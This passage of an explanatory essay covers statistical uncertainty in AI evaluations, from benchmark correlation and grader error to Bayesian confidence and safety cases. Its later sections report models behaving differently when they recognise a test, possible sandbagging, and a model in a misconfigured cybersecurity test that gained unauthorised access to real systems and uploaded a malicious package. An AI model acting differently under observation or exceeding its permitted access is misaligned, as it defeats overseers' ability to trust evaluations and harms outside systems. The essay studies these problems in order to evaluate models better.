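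The correlation between related problems varies greatly between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, where each school mathematics problem is a template with many variants, and on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects. For a small mathematics model, the correlation between variants of the same GSM-Symbolic template was about 0.74. For a typical SWE-bench entry, the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04.

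Qiu then kept the GSM-Symbolic test at 100 problems and changed the number of templates. With 100 templates and one variant of each, the standard deviation of scores across repeated draws was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A team comparing two models on 10-template tests could easily see a ten-point difference due to chance.

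Clustered standard errors cannot fully correct for having so few templates, because ten templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates differ. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also covered the true value too rarely in small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups came close to the target coverage. Qiu estimated the correlation from separate questions and widened the intervals to match, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. But the correlation depends on both the model and the benchmark, so an estimate for one agent may not suit another.

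It is better to avoid the problem when designing the test. If the vendor doubled the number of variants from five to ten, at a correlation of 0.5, the resulting 400 cases would be worth about 73 independent ones, up from 67. Writing 40 new situations with five variants each would also bring the total to 400, but those 400 would be worth about 133.

### The same questions or similar ones

All of these intervals treat the 200 cases as a sample from a larger population of requests, so they describe what NIST calls generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only those 200 cases, so its only sampling uncertainty comes from randomness in the agent's responses. If the agent always responded identically to the same case, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 98%, with no interval.

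Miller separates these two kinds of uncertainty in one equation. The variance of an average score over *n* independent questions is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question)/*n*.

Scores vary between questions because the agent finds some harder than others, and within a question because the agent may answer it correctly once and wrongly the next time. Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, two runs of each question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. Running the refund agent on the same 200 cases a thousand times would measure its accuracy on those cases very precisely, but would leave its accuracy on other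 requests uncertain.

NIST's report on this subject, published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3, proposes a more detailed analysis. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability *p*, where

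log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

The analyst assumes that the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates them together with the models' abilities from all the results. The fitted curve describes questions of this type in general, so the analyst can use it to calculate how a model would do on questions outside the benchmark.

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. The simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √*n*, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy because they included uncertainty from the choice of questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy,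 but averaging several runs of each question made them narrower, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. If the difficulties do not follow the assumed curve, for example because a benchmark mixes very easy questions with nearly impossible ones, the narrow intervals may be wrong. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check its assumptions and can also reveal problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

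The method can also reveal differences behind equal scores. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, while on the logic task the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The refund vendor ran one agent once on each case, so it could not tell whether the agent would always fail a given case or had failed it by chance.

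### Equal scores, different failures

Princeton's reliability study has since grown from 14 models to 15, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The published version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), ran agents five times on each task from two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as finding information on the web, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

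One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. If two agents both have an accuracy of 60%, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the second agent's measured score to about 0.23 on average, so this method makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

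Outcome consistency was low for all models, even though the researchers set adjustable randomness to zero wherever the developers allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out calculations can still change an answer. Larger models were not generally more consistent than smaller ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability measure also included how well the agents tolerated faults and rewordings and how well they judged their own success. Both benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers tested each with a single set of agent software.

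Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The refund agent is closer to perfect accuracy, where the consistency score is less useful because even an agent with a random 2% chance of failing each request would score about 0.92. The vendor would learn more by rerunning the four failed cases. If the agent fails all four every time, and all four involve missed deadlines, the retailer can send such requests to a human. If the agent passes them on the next attempt, the failures may be random, in which case no rule based on request type would catch them.

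Averages also don't show how severe the failures are. When another language model checked the τ-bench conversations for rule violations, the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from overall reliability because averaging could hide rare, catastrophic harm.

An agent with a high pass rate can also be unlikely to get through a day's work without a mistake. If each request has a 98% chance of success and the requests are independent, the chance that the agent handles 50 in a row correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The Wilson interval for the true pass rate, 95.0% to 99.2%, becomes a range of about 8% to 67% over 50 requests. The retailer therefore knows very little about how often the agent would handle 50 requests without a mistake.

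The 36% chance of getting all 50 requests right applies both to an agent that fails at random and to one that always fails the same 2% of requests, as long as the 50 requests are an independent sample from the same mix. The two agents behave differently when one type of request is repeated, such as when a product recall leads 50 customers to ask for the same refund. The agent with fixed failures may get all 50 right or all 50 wrong. The agent with random failures still has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right, and will make one mistake on average.

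### Overlapping intervals

Now suppose the retailer is choosing between two agents that took the same 100-question test. Agent A passed 83 questions, which gives a Wilson interval of 74.5% to 89.1%, and agent B passed 87, which gives 79.0% to 92.2%. The test does not prove that B is better, but it is a common mistake to conclude from the overlapping intervals that there is no difference between the agents.

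*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, an article on health surveys, explains that two rates differ significantly if their 95% intervals do not overlap, but may also differ significantly if the intervals overlap. Significant here means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. Requiring no overlap is too strict because the difference must then exceed the sum of the two margins of error. When the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is less than SE_A + SE_B because both samples are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

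If, on a larger test, A passed 830 of 1,000 questions and B passed 870 of a different 1,000, their 95% Wilson intervals would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. These overlap slightly, even though a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time between equally good agents. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to a proper test at the 5% level.

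When both agents answer the same questions, the retailer can measure the gap between them more precisely by comparing their scores question by question. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the two scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Hard questions tend to be hard for both agents, so much of the variation cancels out. If the agents' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with two unrelated sets of questions.

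The totals of 83 and 87 are not enough for this calculation. B might have passed every question that A passed, plus four more. Miller's formula then puts B's advantage between 0.1 and 7.9 percentage points. Alternatively, A might have passed 13 questions that B failed, while B passed 17 that A failed. The totals would be the same, but the interval would run from 6.8 points in favour of A to 14.8 points in favour of B.

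Even the first of these intervals overstates the evidence. If the agents were equally good, each of the four questions on which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all four would favour the same agent is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, well above the usual 5% threshold. Bowyer and colleagues also found in simulations that paired intervals from the textbook method covered the true difference too rarely in small tests. If B had passed six questions that A failed and failed none that A passed, for a total of 89, the chance would be about 3%. That difference would count as significant even though the separate intervals for 83% and 89% overlap.

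A result of 83 against 87 on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence for B at best. It is also poor evidence that the agents are equally good, because a test this small would often miss a real four-point difference. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. This calculation assumes that an agent's score on each question doesn't vary from run to run. If the evaluator marks a single answer to each question as right or wrong, Miller's formula gives about 3,900 questions under otherwise similar assumptions. Running each question several times reduces this number, but never below about 970.

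## What does the error bar leave out?

The intervals around the refund agent's 98% assume that the vendor marked every case correctly, chose cases like the retailer's own, and tested the version now on sale. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the result may contain a systematic error, which shifts results in one direction and does not shrink with more of the same tests. A larger test can make the result more misleading. If the vendor ran 20,000 cases and the agent again passed 98%, the 95% interval would run from 97.8% to 98.2%. That would exclude a true rate of 95%, which the interval from 200 cases just includes.

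### If 3% of the passes are wrong

Suppose a language model graded the 200 cases, and 3% of the 196 passes it awarded, about six, were mistakes. The agent then handled 190 cases correctly, so its pass rate was 95%, and the Wilson interval shifts from 95.0–99.2% to 91.0–97.3%. A retailer with 10,000 requests a month should expect about 500 badly handled requests instead of 200. If one of the six was a large wrong payment, the claim of "no serious errors" is false, and the upper bound on the rate of such errors rises from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

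The grader caught only four of the agent's ten failures, even though only 3% of its passes were wrong. When an agent rarely fails, a grader can miss most of the failures and still look reliable, agreeing with a careful human on 97% of cases.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader with two numbers. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. If the agent's true accuracy is *θ*, the expected pass rate is

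*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The refund agent's grader accepted every correct response (*q*₁ = 1) and rejected four of the ten incorrect ones (*q*₀ = 0.4), so the formula corrects 98% to 0.38/0.4, or 95%. Other graders make scores too low. One that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any accuracy above it. It also shrinks a real gap of ten points between two agents to six.

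The vendor can estimate a grader's errors by asking people to recheck a sample of its grades, but the sample adds its own uncertainty. If people recheck 100 of the passes and find three wrong, the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be from 1.0% to 8.5%. Combined with the uncertainty from testing only 200 cases, this gives a range of roughly 89% to 97% for the agent's true pass rate, assuming the recorded failures were real. Most of that range's width comes from the recheck, so running more test cases would hardly narrow it. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an evaluator needs about 200 human-checked responses to get an interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited test cases.

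The people who recheck the grades make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that evaluators who treat human labels as the truth measure how often the grader agrees with people, not how often it is right. Evaluators who know the human error rates can correct for them, as long as the people and the grader do not tend to make the same mistakes. If the staff who wrote the grader's instructions also do the rechecking, they may misread the refund policy the same way the grader does and miss its errors.

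### Tests that reject correct answers

A grader that follows its answer key perfectly will still give wrong results if the key is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability. A model is given a description of a problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI built this set in 2024 by asking experts to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark.

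OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

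These flaws push scores down. They affected 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement could have come from faults in the benchmark. The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that were difficult for its model.

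OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, such as one described by The Decoder, where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The best models scored 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the models must have passed some of the broken ones.

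OpenAI's two methods of auditing SWE-Bench Pro also produced different results. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. The engineers thought tests checking too little were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An evaluator who used these audits to correct a score would need to include the disagreement between them in the corrected score's uncertainty.

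### Questions the model has already seen

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found an error that pushes scores up. The tasks come from public code that developers use to train models, so a model's training data may have included the solutions. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word.

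GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, but this is not an estimate of how much the score was inflated, because OpenAI did not show that memory explained all 31 successes, and memory could also have helped with ordinary tasks.

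This inflation does not necessarily cancel out the effect of the faulty tests. The tests lower the scores of models that have not seen the tasks, while exposure raises the scores of those that have, so a ranking may partly reflect what each developer included in its training data.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that benchmark answers leak onto the public web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Evaluators can estimate how much leaked answers affect the score by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results, although the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones.

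### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or property it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

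Poor construct validity can make a score too high or too low. AIME, a mathematics competition that evaluators often reuse as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers. Conversely, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong will score too low.

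An evaluator can measure the effect of format by testing formatting skill separately or allowing another attempt. Other gaps between the test and what a buyer cares about are harder to measure. The refund vendor might pass any conversation that ends with the correct payment, while the retailer also cares whether the customer had to ask three times. In the travel-planning test, no amount of sampling could settle which of the two scoring rules was right for a particular buyer.

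### Too little effort, or effort on the wrong cases

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do, and too little of it makes a model look less capable than it is. In an older example, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with better tools. More recently, *Best Practice*, a guide from the nine countries and the European Union that make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, pointed evaluators to research by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that research, larger budgets for each attempt led to higher success rates on cybersecurity tasks.

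Evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops rising, but this doesn't help if they run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the results to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. An interval around the score would have described success on those 38 tasks, not on the harder ones METR had yet to write.

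Effort can also make a score too high. If evaluators adjust their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions, then report its score on that same set, part of the score comes from prompts that happen to suit those questions. The network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions for the final test. If the refund vendor had set aside 60 of its 200 cases and the agent had passed 59 of them, the interval would run from 91.1% to 99.7%, which is wider than the interval from all 200 cases but free of this error.

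The software that runs a model on the benchmark tasks also affects its score. The research group Epoch AI reports on its benchmark results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, that it significantly upgraded this software in February 2026. If a newer model scored higher after the upgrade, some of its lead might therefore come from the software.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers now report signs of this in their system cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of this awareness as significant and noted that the model did not always mention it. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

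To adjust a model's safety results for test awareness, a reader needs to know how often the model recognises tests, and also how much and in which direction this changes its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a judge model and readings of the tested model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's card for the model gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed as a result.

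One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These results are tentative, since they come from one task and a couple of days' work, but they suggest that recognising a test can make a model look more honest than it would otherwise be. The 34% may also be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some runs even without the added sentence.

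On tests of dangerous abilities, sandbagging could lower the score instead. A safety report that combines both kinds of test could then make the model look better behaved and less capable than it is.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Evaluators are sometimes wrong about the test itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

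An accidental internet connection can raise an ability score by letting a model look up answers. In this case, it also led Anthropic to judge the models' behaviour too favourably at first. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they thought their targets were simulated. When researchers later reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

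Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. None of the tests had combined an impossible cybersecurity task with mixed signs of whether the setting was real, so the small difference in scores was weak evidence of how the two versions would behave in that situation.

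Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 75% to 87% if the runs were independent. This interval doesn't account for differences between the test and real use. Anthropic cautions against taking the rate at face value because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. The models were also correct when they concluded that this test was a simulation.

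Evaluators can check for known faults, for example by confirming that a test machine cannot reach an outside address. Finding every past mistake is harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar severity.

### Changes after the test

A result can also become outdated before anyone uses it. METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. METR directed readers to a more recent assessment based on much more internal information.

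Further training can change behaviour considerably. Anthropic scored models on biased reasoning in simulated situations, from 1 (best) to 10. A snapshot from midway through Mythos 5's training averaged about 5.2, and the finished model averaged 4.1. Another version, which Anthropic trained from the same snapshot with more exercises on appropriate behaviour, averaged 2.8. The snapshot's score would have been a poor estimate of either later score.

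A provider can also change how it runs a model without retraining it, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Customers' behavior can also change. If people discover that the refund agent accepts a particular excuse, more of them will use it, and the old test cases will no longer resemble the requests the agent receives. The vendor can rerun its tests after each update and compare new requests with old ones, but it can't measure how customers will behave next year.

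### Declaring what nobody can measure

Grading errors are the easiest of these problems to include in an interval, because people can recheck a random sample of grades. Evaluators can partly correct for exposure, weak elicitation and test recognition by comparing results with those from new questions, larger budgets or different prompts. An evaluator that has only a plausible range for an error can report the result for several values in that range. The refund agent's 98% becomes about 97% if 1% of the passes were wrong, 95% if 3% were and 90% if 8% were. But an evaluator can't learn from any sample of test cases whether the vendor has left out a type of request that nobody thought of, or whether a model has an ability that nobody knew how to bring out. It can only state its assumption that neither is the case and give reasons for believing it.

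In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulation should require AI developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Their list covers assumptions about tests for dangerous abilities in existing models and about forecasts for future ones. The forecasts rely on precursors, which are abilities that evaluators expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The table summarises whether Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify each assumption. Their answers often differ between misuse by people and harm by a model acting on its own.

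| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Possibly for misuse; much harder for a model acting on its own |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse; unclear for a model acting on its own |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's abilities well enough | Possibly for misuse; unclear for a model acting on its own |
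| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for a model acting on its own |
| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Similar difficulties to existing models |
| The dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Evaluators have brought out the precursors well enough | Similar difficulties to existing models |
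| Precursors appear early enough for testers to catch them | No, because nobody can predict the gap |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts of future abilities are accurate enough | No track record yet |

Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications where safe, and outside experts would review them. High-risk development would stop if tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if the experts did not think the assumptions held with very high probability.

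Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the assumptions cannot yet be justified. They think no developer could meet the requirement for models that might cause harm on their own, so the rule would in practice stop high-risk development until the science improved, a consequence they accept. A regulator who did not want to stop development could still require developers to publish the list of assumptions, so that readers would know what a reassuring result depended on.

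Publishing the list would not reveal every problem, and Barnett and Thiergart do not present it as exhaustive. It omits whether the graders were accurate and whether the test environment was set up as intended. For example, a developer could defend all ten assumptions even if it had run its cybersecurity tests on the open internet.

Some developers already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, including that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The following month, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", and attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

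## How can evidence be turned into a stated confidence, and how can that be checked?

The refund agent made no serious errors in 200 test cases, and the retailer may have a list of the assumptions behind that result. It still needs the probability that serious errors are rare enough to accept. The 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate does not give that probability. To calculate it, the retailer also has to state what it believed about that rate before the test.

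### Updating on 200 clean cases

Bayesian statistics represents that earlier belief as a prior, which spreads probability over every possible error rate. The test result then shifts probability towards the rates that made it likely. If the agent makes a serious error on a share *q* of requests, the chance of 200 clean cases is (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand. Multiplying the prior by that chance, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

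Pr(*q* < *x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)²⁰¹.

The probability that the agent makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of requests is therefore about 87%, up from 1% before the test. The probability that it makes them on fewer than 0.1% is only about 18%. The rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0% and about 1.5%, a range called a 95% credible interval. Its upper end matches the earlier bound, but that bound did not depend on a prior and did not give a probability for the agent's error rate.

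A uniform prior implies an even chance that the agent makes serious errors on more than half of all requests, which is implausible for a product on sale. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on error rates close to 0% and 100%. It gives about 96% confidence in the first claim and 47% in the second. When no errors have been observed, the choice of prior can change the stated confidence considerably.

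Both calculations also assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose the retailer is 80% confident that it does. If the test does not resemble real use, its result may be irrelevant, and the probability that the error rate is under 1% could be anything from 0 to 1. With the uniform prior, the overall probability is then

0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × (anything from 0 to 1),

which is between about 69% and 89%. More cases from the same source could never raise the lower end above 80%. To get further, the retailer would have to find out how well the test matches its own customers, for example by running the agent on last year's requests.

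*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for self-driving vehicles that move to a new setting. In its example, a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it levels off.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

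Few assessors could defend a complete prior, but many could defend a single statement, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit such a statement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list work on the method going back to Bishop and colleagues in 2011, including later work by Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao.

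Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out the case of an assessor who begins with confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*, and who wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding limit *p*. The least favourable prior puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst rate that the assessor's belief allows. It puts the rest just above *p*, where the claim is false but a test is least likely to expose it. After *n* cases without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

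*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The table applies this to the refund agent. In the last three rows, the assessor has some confidence before the test that serious errors affect no more than 1 in 10,000 requests, perhaps because a separate program limits payments.

| Belief before the test | Rate below 1% | Rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 87% | 18% |
| Jeffreys prior | 96% | 47% |
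| 10% confident of at most 1 in 10,000 | at least 45% | at least 12% |
| 50% confident of at most 1 in 10,000 | at least 88% | at least 54% |
| 80% confident of at most 1 in 10,000 | at least 97% | at least 83% |

An assessor who was 80% confident before the test that the rate was below 0.1% can claim 83% confidence after it. A report that gave only the 83% would not show how little of that confidence came from the test.

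An assessor's prior confidence can greatly reduce or increase the amount of testing needed. A RAND Corporation study calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% confident of that would need 476 million.

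Suppose the cars complete the 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim about another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, they need about 19 million more miles, and at 80% they need about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor had strong prior evidence about safety there, but has only the comparison between the cities to rely on for the second.

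A prior that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. Take the assessor who starts 50% confident that the rate of serious errors is at most 1 in 10,000. For the claim that the rate is below 1%, the least favourable prior puts the other 50% just above 1%. After the agent passes 200 cases, that prior gives an 80% chance of no serious errors in the next 1,000 requests. But an agent with a 1% error rate would probably have failed the test already. An agent with a rate of about 0.23% would pass 200 cases 63% of the time but get through the next 1,000 requests only 10% of the time, so putting the other 50% there lowers the prediction to 59%. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative to the claim. It is also relative to the statistical model, and they report that even a small correlation between test outcomes can change the results significantly.

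### Combining different kinds of evidence

A decision usually depends on more than one test. Developers can combine the evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause the retailer unacceptable losses. Narrower supporting claims could be that serious errors are rare, that the payment limit works, and that staff notice unusual refunds within a day. The evidence would be the test results, a proof about the program that enforces the limit, and records of how quickly staff spotted planted errors.

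*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers first check whether the narrower claims would establish the main one if they were all true. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and judge whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. They consider probabilities only after these steps.

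*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the model down within another. Each step had its own evidence and conditions, which made seven components in all. If the components are independent and all necessary, their probabilities multiply, so overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.3% in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach such levels, and the seven components covered only a fragment of the full case.

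Multiplication also penalises thoroughness, because splitting a vague claim into ten precise ones, each slightly uncertain, lowers the overall confidence even if the argument is now better. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed multiplying, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use. The right calculation depends on how the claims are related, which the paper illustrates with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

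| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they are related | at least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each makes the next more likely (89% and 95% once the earlier ones hold) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| All address the same doubts, so the strongest one decides | 90% |
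| Each is an independent way of reaching the same conclusion | 99.7% |

Multiplying the confidences was right for the seven-day claim because each step depends on the one before, and the estimates already allowed for that. It would be wrong for two independent checks of the same claim. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automated analysis. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

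They then multiply the 99.5% by 90% confidence that the methods are independent, which gives 89.5%. This step is harder to accept, because the result is lower than the 95% that testing alone supported, even though a second check has found nothing wrong. If the methods are not independent, the engineers still have the testing evidence, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Lin and colleagues show that an AI agent that reports its own confidence can be well calibrated about each step of a task but poorly calibrated about the whole task, because an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

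Doubt about the argument can matter more than the risk the argument estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to include it:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong),

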